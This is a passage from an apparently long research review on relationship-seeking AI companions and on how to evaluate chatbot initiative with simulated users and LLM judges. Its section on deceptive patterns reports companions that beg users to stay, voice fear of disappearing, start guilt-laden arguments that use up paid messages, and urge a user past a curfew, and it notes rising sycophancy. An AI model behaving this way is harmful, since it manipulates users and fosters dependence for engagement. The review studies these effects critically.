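A much larger experiment made that separation possible. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. The researchers use "relationship-seeking" to mean humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, growing self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user.

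A system prompt could have set the level of relationship-seeking, but users can persuade a model to drop a prompted style. When simulated users asked prompted models mid-chat to change their style, for example to act more like a tool, the models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another such list, which a program adds at one layer:

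> new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is intensely warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Even at somewhat stronger settings, requests to change style changed the model's score by less than a quarter of a point.

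They applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. The researchers assigned each person to one of five settings of the vector from −1 to 1, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had just one conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

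The table shows how much higher people in the main trial scored with the relationship-seeking settings (0.5 and 1) than with the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). Every measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
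| Relying on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

### Liking and attachment move apart

In the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people had grown a little tired of the warm models and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. This fits the prediction that friendliness matters most at the start.

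For training, developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

Attachment, however, increased. Each week, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and those ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, slightly faster with the warmer models. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood, and that decline was also faster with the warmer models.

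Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research. People normally want what they like, but wanting can persist or grow while liking fades. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking the chatbot less. Relationship-seeking settings produced about 4 extra cases of this pattern per 100 people, and about 9 per 100 among people who also discussed emotional topics.

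The evidence for dependence is suggestive at best. The researchers defined this group by rising and falling ratings, not by any clinical sign of addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it.

A test of behaviour is similarly ambiguous. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, with odds about twice as high as after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye to the coldest model unusually often, so on average the warm models had no significant advantage. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

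### How much warmth is enough

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, the most intense setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot puts people off when it displays more emotion or claims more lived experience than they expect from a machine.

The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model behaved like their Llama at about λ = 0.3. A builder who adds "be warm and build a relationship" to such a model's prompt starts close to the peak and could easily overshoot it. Raising λ also made the Llama more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on tests of this tendency, called sycophancy, rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5.

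Giving the chatbot memory had no measurable effect on how much people liked it or on their wellbeing, although they clearly noticed the difference, rating its apparent recall at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. The warm models also seemed to remember more than the cold ones, even when neither had memory. The researchers gave the model summaries of past conversations and told it to use them, but did not test whether it followed up on details or merely recited them. The result is therefore evidence that memory alone does not help, but a follow-up question like "Did anyone ask about the mites?" might have worked better.

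Relationship-seeking also had no detectable effect after four weeks on mood disorders, general wellbeing, loneliness or social contact. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm model, but that benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, so the emotional chats may have displaced something better without doing direct harm. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

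The trial provides little evidence about initiative between conversations. The researchers paid people to talk on a schedule, so the chatbot never messaged first and nobody could show attachment by opening it more often. The main results also compare models that were warmer than usual with models that were colder than usual, so the differences are larger than a builder would get by making an ordinary model warmer.

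### What companion users say about initiative

People who choose their own AI companion describe its initiative as part of what made the relationship. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 such people, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about romantic AI companions. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of the interviewees had been looking for romance, and several had started by using the chatbot for job applications or creative writing.

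For some users, the relationship began when the chatbot suddenly called them "wife" or "husband". Others valued chatbots that proposed role-play, started shared rituals or disagreed with them. Several counted being "called out" by the companion as a milestone, because they took disagreement as a sign that it had views of its own. More troublingly, some companions resisted changing the topic or ending the conversation, or wrote that they feared disappearing, which often strengthened the user's bond with them.

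The users disagreed about whether to ask for such behaviour. Some wrote custom instructions (a user's own additions to the standing instructions) that specified humour or a particular personality. Others avoided them because they wanted to discover the companion's character and let it choose its own name. This second group seems to value initiative more when nobody has asked for it. Even so, several users recognised that their companion mirrored them. A chatbot that turns affectionate after weeks of affectionate messages may be continuing the style of the conversation, much as it continues its own earlier replies.

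Users worked to keep the relationship stable. They kept documents of milestones and shared facts, pruned them when they grew too long, and set rules about hurtful behaviour. When an update changed the companion, some moved it to another company's model by copying over its instructions and memories. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the mood on the forum, which had been improving, began to decline. A third of the discussions concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. Making a chatbot better at forming bonds therefore also makes its later updates more painful for users.

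Lee and colleagues recruited from communities of enthusiasts, so people who tried a companion and lost interest are mostly missing from their sample. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It surveyed 150 people in intimate relationships, 50 each with a chatbot, a long-distance partner or a partner nearby, and reports that chatbot relationships can be about as satisfying as human ones.

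Their analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups after adjusting for intimacy, age and loneliness. People with chatbots reported less intimacy (5.70 out of 7) than those with long-distance partners (6.16) or nearby partners (6.18). Intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction, so adjusting for it removes any dissatisfaction that comes from the chatbot group's lower intimacy. With 50 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that the groups were equally satisfied. And since everyone was in a current relationship, the survey cannot show how many people would be satisfied if they tried a relationship with a chatbot.

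### Closeness from a fixed list

The strongest evidence that scripts can create closeness comes from laboratory work in which strangers went through increasingly intimate questions. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues gave pairs of students a stack of slips. For 45 minutes, the students took turns reading a slip aloud, and both responded to it before moving on to the next. Other pairs worked through small-talk questions instead.

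Pairs given the personal questions rated their closeness 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for pairs who made small talk, a large difference by the standards of psychology. Among similar students, 30% rated the closest relationship in their lives lower than the average rating in these experiments, though people may use the scale differently in a laboratory.

In a further experiment, the researchers told half the pairs that their task was to get close and did not mention closeness to the rest. On average, telling pairs the goal made no difference to how close they became. The closeness came from the questions and the mutual answers. This is a problem for a builder whose system prompt states the goal ("form a bond with the user") but leaves the exchange one-sided.

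Small talk is also a weak comparison. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* describes a later experiment that added a third group, who got acquainted however they liked. The list of questions again produced the most closeness, but its advantage was clearest over small talk. The list worked as well by video as face to face.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure with a language model in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In the study, 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers to eight questions with a partner. The students believed the exchange was live, but the partner's answers had been written in advance. Six sets of answers came from people who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The other six came from PaLM 2, an old Google model,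 which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer as each of them.

This behaviour is completely scripted by the definition used here, because nothing a participant wrote could change the next answer. Closeness still rose in every condition. The table shows the final ratings, on a nine-point scale, from participants who thought their partner was human.

| Questions | Answers written by people | Answers written by the model |
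|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 |

With personal questions, the model's answers produced more closeness than the human ones, but with small talk the difference was not significant. The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with a stranger because disclosure is risky, and that an invented student does not face that risk. That explanation is based on only twelve sets of answers.

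Unlike the earlier experiment, this one did not find that personal questions worked better than small talk overall, possibly because the partners could not react. Someone who has just described a painful memory may want a response to it, but in this experiment they got only the partner's prepared answer to the same question.

The experiment still refutes the strong claim that a script can't make people feel close. But as in the 1997 work, everyone had agreed to the questions and both sides answered them. The exchange also lasted only 15 minutes, too short for the repetition that can set in when a companion app questions the user every evening. The 1997 procedure was meant to create only a temporary feeling of closeness, and Aron and colleagues doubted that it would produce loyalty or commitment.

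### Telling people that the partner is an AI

Kleinert and colleagues also told some participants that they would be talking to an AI, regardless of whether a human or an AI had written the answers. These participants ended with a closeness rating of 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who expected a human. They also wrote less, averaging 182 words rather than 198, perhaps because they were less motivated. Their closeness still rose by about a point during the exchange.

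The model's advantage over people was smaller when it was labelled as AI, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the experiment could not establish that the label had changed the advantage. The paper's full title is more definite, stating that AI does better than people only when labelled as human.

Whether a partner is labelled a chatbot or a human may matter less in other kinds of conversation. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportively the partner responded, not on which they thought it was. Responding well to good news may require less shared experience than trading personal memories does.

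For builders, honesty about the chatbot's nature seems to cost some closeness but far from all of it.

### When success does harm

A chatbot that forms bonds easily can also exploit them. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes designs that use people's urge to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI.

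Several of the patterns are corrupted versions of the behaviour that builders want:

| What the builder wants | The exploitative version |
|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Every answer ends with praise, a question and an offer of more |
| Self-disclosure | The chatbot claims to blush, and treats ordinary remarks as brave confessions |
| Initiative | The chatbot accuses the user of not loving it, which starts an argument |
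| A lasting bond | The chatbot begs the user not to abandon it |

When one user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew, the companion answered that a few more minutes would not hurt. Another user noticed that arguments quickly used up the free messages, and the app then asked for money. Hiniker and colleagues point out that longer conversations also benefit companies that sell advertising.

Users' willingness to share personal facts is a further concern. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every version of the chatbot, averaging 68 out of 100, and were more comfortable with the warm versions. Some of Masterson's participants praised their chatbot for its privacy, and none mentioned that the company behind it might collect their data. A staged system with a hidden list of things to find out, like the one that steered the conversation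 from fishing to earphones, could exploit this trust.

The position paper collects examples without measuring how common they are. It also can't establish whether the behavior is intended, since a chatbot may beg a user to stay simply because its training text depicts many clingy lovers. The user may be harmed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a company's training rewards long conversations, the company can change that goal, whereas an accidental habit has to be found and trained out.

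### The case for companionship

Many users would object to being called victims. Six of Lee's 13 interviewees said the companion met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and five valued being able to talk without being judged. Several had experienced trauma. Some also had human partners, and a few thought talking to the companion made them easier to live with or more sociable.

Randomised trials have not found such benefits on average. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. These are correlations, but they suggest that an average can hide very different experiences.

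Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, and most of their participants may not have been very lonely. A trial described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* is a better test, because the researchers recruited 296 first-semester university students, at a time when many students are cut off from old friends and have not yet made new ones. According to the headline, the chatbot did not cure their loneliness. The interviews are still good evidence that some people find these relationships valuable, but they do little to show that an app would help another lonely person.

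The same trials also weaken the objection somewhat, because four weeks with a relationship-seeking model did not measurably harm people's wellbeing either. But the people most at risk may be a small minority, and an average would miss them, as it would miss the people who benefit most.

Hiniker and colleagues want regulation, including a ban on optimising chatbots for engagement. They would let designers encourage attachment only when it serves a specific goal of the user's. FitTrack's users had such a goal, because they wanted to exercise more. Those who used the sociable version of Laura grew fonder of her than those who used the plain version, but they exercised no more. A builder who cites a user's goal to justify encouraging attachment should therefore check that the attachment advances that goal.

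## Testing whether the behaviour is natural

Suppose a companion app's team replaces "be curious about the user" with a conditional instruction and wants to know whether the chatbot has improved. They have to decide what to count, who plays the user, who judges the conversations and how long to observe the chatbot. A poor decision on any of these can make a worse chatbot look better.

### What to count

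The easiest things to count are questions, messages and personal facts. All three can rise while the conversation gets worse.

A question rate doesn't measure whether each question fits the conversation. The hiker's first chatbot asked a stock question in each of its three replies, so it scores three times as high for curiosity as the better chatbot, which asked only one question, about the compass.

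Chats can grow longer because users enjoy them, but also because users have to correct misunderstandings or answer the same question twice. The speed of the software matters too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses 324,029 conversations on a site where people compare chatbots. When the first answer took about twice as long as usual, the share of users who asked a second question fell by a little over one percentage point. The effect is small, but a faster new version could lead to somewhat longer chats without conversing any better.

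Scoring a chatbot by how many personal facts it collects rewards it for asking questions as if it were filling in a form. In the fishing experiment, adding advice to the prompt produced more answers but also more chats that contained an abrupt message.

The definition of organic behaviour suggests three better checks: for dependence on what the user has said, for variation and for stopping.

A reader can test for dependence by looking at one of the chatbot's questions alongside four conversations and guessing which one it came from. "Do you have any pets?" gives no clue, so readers would be right about a quarter of the time. Almost anyone could match "Did anyone ask about the mites?" to the conversation with the beekeeper. A chatbot could pass by repeating the user's words, so the reader should also note whether the message asks for or adds anything new.

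The team can test variation by comparing the questions the chatbot asks different users with those it asks one user across reruns of the same conversation. Natural questions should differ more between users than between reruns. If the chatbot asks ten bakers with ten different problems the same question about a favourite loaf, the behaviour is scripted. If it asks one baker about loaves in one run, pets in another and holidays in a third, the questions vary at random.

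To test whether the chatbot drops a subject when it should, the team can write conversations in which the user ignores a question, answers it fully or says goodbye, and count how often the chatbot returns to the subject within its next three replies. A chatbot that never asks anything would pass this test, so the team also needs to test messages that deserve a question, and should report both results. Either result alone can mislead. For example, the model that Wu and colleagues trained asked more often about ambiguous requests, but also about clear ones.

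These checks can show that behaviour is organic, but not that users like it.

### ProactiveEval, an automated test of initiative

Many researchers use language models both to play the user and to judge the chatbot. *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, August 2025), for example, tests 22 models this way in 328 environments. Each environment describes a user and something that gives the chatbot a reason to speak. The environments cover recommendations, persuasion, unclear instructions, following up on earlier conversations, computer problems and help through smart glasses.

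The test has two parts with separate scores. In target planning, the model reads the environment and writes an aim for the conversation, with steps towards it. A judge compares this plan with a reference plan and scores it from 1 to 10. In dialogue guidance, the model receives an aim and its steps, opens the conversation and leads a simulated user towards the aim in at most six turns. The simulated user has one of three levels of agreeableness, which makes 984 conversations per model. The judge gives each conversation one score from 1 to 10, based on whether the model went step by step, used what it knew about the user, struck a suitable tone, kept its messages clear and sounded natural.

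GPT-4o wrote the environments, played the user, decided when the conversation had reached its aim and judged the results. The researchers made planning harder by scattering the important details and adding irrelevant ones, until at most one of three trial models could find the right aim.

Several models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before replying. The table gives average scores for some of the models. The DeepSeek figures come from two related models, V3 without thinking and R1 with it.

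| Model | Planning | Planning, with thinking | Guidance | Guidance, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.40 | 9.01 | 8.95 |
| DeepSeek | 6.54 | 7.60 | 8.78 | 8.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.43 | 6.81 | 8.55 | 8.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 | 6.51 | 8.50 | 8.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.25 | 6.52 | 8.34 | 8.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.93 | – | 8.06 | – |

Of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without thinking, all planned at least slightly better with it, but five were slightly worse at guidance. Working out a good aim therefore seems to be a different skill from pursuing it smoothly. Some thinking models packed several steps into their opening message, which left the user little to contribute. Others leaked labels such as "sub-target 1" or wrote several turns at once.

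### What a narrow range of scores can show

When run without thinking, all 17 models scored between 8.06 and 9.01 for guidance. A small 7-billion-parameter model scored lowest, and one of the best models of its time scored highest. Eight of the 17 scored between 8.48 and 8.61. When the researchers repeated the evaluation three times for two models, the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.21, so the order of those eight may mean little.

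Either the models guide conversations almost equally well, or the test is too easy to separate them. One of the researchers' experiments suggests that it is too easy. They removed the aim from 60 environments, so that models had to find their own direction. The small model's score fell from 8.15 to 6.05 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 8.92 to 7.98, which widened the gap from 0.77 to 1.93. A companion app's chatbot usually has to decide for itself what to bring up, so the harder version of the test is closer to its job.

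The standard for naturalness is also easy to meet. A message should be conversational and avoid odd formatting and leaked labels, so a stock question such as "How are you feeling today?" passes. The scores can therefore reveal gross faults, as with a small thinking model that scored only 6.82, but they are poor evidence that a chatbot asks good questions. ProactBench is stricter in this respect because each of its hidden rubrics concerns a particular moment in a particular conversation.

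The researchers checked the judge, GPT-4o, by scoring 50 samples themselves. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, with partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.83 for planning and 0.72 for guidance, both high. But the researchers applied the same written standards as the judge, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o followed those standards, not that a user would have found the conversation natural.

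### Who plays the user

Simulated users are cheap, patient and available at any hour, but they are also much nicer than real people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. These six also volunteered more about their relationships and plans, expressed joy more often and praised the chatbot much more.

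This bias is especially bad for a test of curiosity, because a user who answers every question at length and thanks the chatbot for asking can make a string of questions look like natural rapport. A seventh simulator, which its developers had trained on real users' messages, generally behaved more like people, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

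The same bias affects how well a chatbot appears to do its job. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Very short messages made up 29% of the people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when the agent got something wrong, while simulators tended to politely try another approach.

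Telling the simulator to act more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A better method is to make the simulated user's openness depend on how the chatbot behaves. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a list of things to talk about, from plain facts through feelings to deep vulnerabilities. The user may mention feelings only after the chatbot has accurately reflected a feeling, and deep vulnerabilities only after it has kept doing so and handled an earlier disclosure well. If the chatbot lectures or judges, the user withdraws. A chatbot therefore can't score well just by asking more questions.

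Their experiments also show that scores and rankings can depend on the simulator. They ranked 12 companion chatbots using different simulated users and the same judge. Replacing their trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 raised the scores by about half a point but moved no chatbot more than two places. Training the simulator without each persona's gate information left the scores about the same but moved chatbots by up to three places. Repeating the original test moved them by up to one place. A team that tests its old version with one simulator and its new version with another could therefore mistake the effect of changing simulators for an improvement in the chatbot.

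The gates are still a theory of how people open up. In real conversations, people made deep disclosures more often after a gate had opened, but the gates did not reliably predict how much a person would eventually reveal. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no evidence that their judge's scores match how people feel.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for simulated users. The study collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for mathematics tutoring or writing. It then profiled each person's knowledge, preferences and habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback. When the simulated users were given the most useful parts of these profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A tutoring conversation cost $0.09 with a simulated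 user and $5.33 with a person.

Those correlations concern averages over groups of conversations, so they are more useful for comparing models than for judging a single chat. The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulators were imitating, so a team has to collect some human conversations before it can save money on the rest. The study covered only single sessions with a definite task.

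### What an LLM judge can see

Judges are most reliable when the answer is visible in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Across 21 measures, median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate (0.69), but poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of that person's experiences and feelings (0.29). Gemini tended to agree with the experts where they agreed with one another.

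It is therefore better to ask a judge whether the chatbot asked for something the user had already said than whether it seems interested. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.5's judgements correlated with people's at only 0.34 for the intention behind everyday messages and 0.35 for their style, in a sample of 50.

A judge's average score is more dependable than its verdict on a single sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between judges and people of 0.14 to 0.60 for individual samples, depending on the trait, and much better agreement on each model's average. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a stronger result from 360 conversations about programming. Its judge agreed well with people about naturalness, with a kappa of 0.70, and ranked the systems correctly wherever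 people had found a clear difference. This result may not carry over to a companion app, because the range of what sounds natural is narrower in a conversation with a coding agent than in one about someone's father.

Judging is hardest when it depends on what a particular person wanted. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots on emotional and everyday topics. After each conversation, they went back through it turn by turn and ranked three replies: the original, a revision based on their stated preferences, and one they had written themselves. Eleven models then tried to predict the rankings. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 64.6% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models' rankings were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the participants'. When participants had rated a conversation poorly,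 two models never correctly identified what had felt wrong.

The study had only eleven participants, and newer models may predict better. But the participants were the actual users, so the study is more relevant to rapport than any comparison between a judge and outside readers.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges can also give scores that are too high. GPT-5.1 scored the customer-service agent higher on human-likeness than the people who had dealt with it did, by about 55% of the length of the scale. It scored the agent slightly lower than they did on whether the agent had done its job.

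High scores also make it hard to check a judge. Suppose a person and a judge each pick 93 of 100 conversations at random and give them top marks. They will agree on about 87 of the 100 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be close to zero. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, a judge and human raters gave one system the same score in 86.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the ratings were high. A team should check its judge on a set that includes many bad conversations.

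### People disagree too

LLM judges and people disagree partly because people disagree among themselves. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two conversations would satisfy the user more. They agreed with LLM judges in 59% of ratings and with each other in 47%. The annotators called 22% of pairs a tie, while the two judges did so for only 0.6% and 7.4%. When both judges picked the same winner, annotators who didn't call a tie agreed with them 83% of the time, so agreement between two judges is better evidence of what people prefer than one judge's confident choice.

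Social qualities are especially hard to rate from a transcript. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations themselves and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

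> k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With about five raters per conversation, reliability is still poor, at 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. By the same formula, reaching 0.7 would take 14 raters per conversation for rapport and 18 for humanness. A team that only wants to compare two chatbot versions can usually do better by spreading its raters over more conversations, since it needs reliable averages rather than a reliable score for each conversation.

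People who judge chatbots from transcripts can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had people read 2,240 simulated conversations and 70 real ones. In the first of two studies, readers rated the simulated conversations 0.23 points more natural on a five-point scale, mainly because they gave low ratings to real conversations with the companion app Replika. Readers also found chatbots slightly less likeable when they showed companionship behaviours, especially when they claimed a relationship with the user. In the month-long trial of warmth, though, users liked relationship-seeking models more than cold ones. The trial and *CompanionSim* covered different behaviours and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but the outside readers' ratings again didn't show what users feel.

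Users also differ in how they rate the same model. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of people who had used the same model to write about the same topic. In 78.5% of these pairs, the two people rated the interaction differently out of 10, and in 41.9% their ratings were more than a point apart. A handful of enthusiastic testers could easily be people who rate the model higher than most users would.

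### One message or a whole chat

A conversation can have mostly good messages and still fail. If each of eight messages has a 90% chance of seeming natural, and the chances are independent, the proportion of chats that are natural throughout is:

> 0.9⁸ = 0.43

The same calculation can also convert a rate per chat into a rate per message. In the fishing experiment, 22% of GPT-4o's chats had no abrupt message. The eighth root of 0.22 is 0.83, which corresponds to about 83% of messages not being abrupt.

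| Messages that seem natural | Eight-message chats natural throughout | Twenty-message chats natural throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 23% | 2% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |

Real faults are not independent, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose 100 chats of eight messages contain 80 bad messages, or 10%. If the bad messages all fall in ten chats, 90 chats are clean, but if they are spread across 80 chats, only 20 are. A team should report both rates, because the message rate measures how often the chatbot slips and the chat rate measures how many users see at least one slip.

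Researchers have evaluated both single messages and whole conversations for years. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares message ratings, conversation ratings and side-by-side choices. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) proposes yes-or-no labels for specific behaviours in each message, and scores a conversation by the share of messages that show the behaviour. Labelling each message suits a check for repeated questions, since it is easy to see which message repeats one.

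The choice of unit helps explain why ProactiveEval's scores look so much better than the human ratings of abruptness. An average of 8.3 out of 10 and a pass rate of 22% could describe the same conversations, if the average counts good messages and the pass rate counts conversations with eight good messages in a row. ProactiveEval also gave models an aim that suited the user, while the fishing experiment often forced them to connect two unrelated subjects. The models were mostly different, and GPT-4o judged ProactiveEval while people judged the fishing experiment. Without training for the task, GPT-4o had missed most of the messages that people found abrupt, so a lenient judge may account for part of the difference, but these figures don't show how much.

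### What people like now and what helps later

Even a perfect record of users' immediate preferences can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

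*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found, in an experiment on personal conflicts, that sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of quality and their willingness to return, but made them less willing to repair the conflict. A team that tracked only satisfaction and return visits would have missed this harm. *Position* (2026) argues that preference ratings from single sessions build a bias towards sycophancy into models, because they reward a reply for how it feels in the moment.

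A questionnaire can at least separate the two. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies twice, first by what the person asking would most want at that moment and then by what would help in the longer run. The second ranking is still only a prediction. To learn what a chatbot does over weeks, a team has to follow people for that long. In the month-long trial, for example, the warm models lost much of their early lead in engagement, which a single session could not have shown.

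A smaller human test is the cheaper way to address the gap between simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a varied selection of the same tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### A procedure for a small team

A team of two or three can apply these lessons together in about six weeks. The numbers below are suggestions. The team should write down what would count as an improvement before it sees any results.

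1. **Fixed messages.** Collect 60 user messages with the conversation that led up to each. Choose 20 that deserve a question, 20 that need only an answer, and 20 in which the user ignores a question, finishes a subject or leaves. Two people sort them separately and replace any they disagree about. Run the old and new versions three times on each message. This shows whether the new version is better at choosing when to ask, at least by the team's own idea of a good moment, which users may not share.

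2. **Matching.** Give someone outside the team 40 of the chatbot's questions, each with four conversations to choose from. If they do little better than 10 out of 40, the questions are stock ones. A high score means that the questions depend on the user, but a question about the beekeeper's father would also be easy to match, and she might hate it.

3. **Simulated chats.** Run 100 conversations per version with the same simulator and the same user profiles. Include users who answer in three words, change the subject and never give praise. Then read the worst conversations. This is a good way to find loops, repeated questions and goodbyes that the chatbot won't accept. It can't tell the team how often real users will run into them.

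4. **Judging.** Have two LLM judges from different developers answer yes-or-no questions about each message, such as whether it repeats an earlier question. Before relying on them, compare their answers with two people's labels for 100 messages, at least a third of them bad. The team can then count faults across thousands of messages, but should not ask the judges for a verdict on rapport.

5. **Real conversations.** Have 40 people talk with both versions, in random order, about something they actually want to discuss. Straight afterwards, they mark any message that seemed out of place and say which version they would rather use again, and which helped more. If 27 of the 40 prefer the new version, chance is an unlikely explanation. A smaller majority settles little. Even if 60% of all users preferred the new version, a test of this size would reach 27 only about one time in five.

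6. **Four weeks of use.** Assign 40 new people at random to the old or new version, 20 to each, and let them use it as they like. Ask the same questions in the first and last weeks, and look for questions that users have started to ignore. With so few people, the team can notice boredom and repetition but will miss all except large differences in wellbeing. If none of the 20 people with the new version comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.
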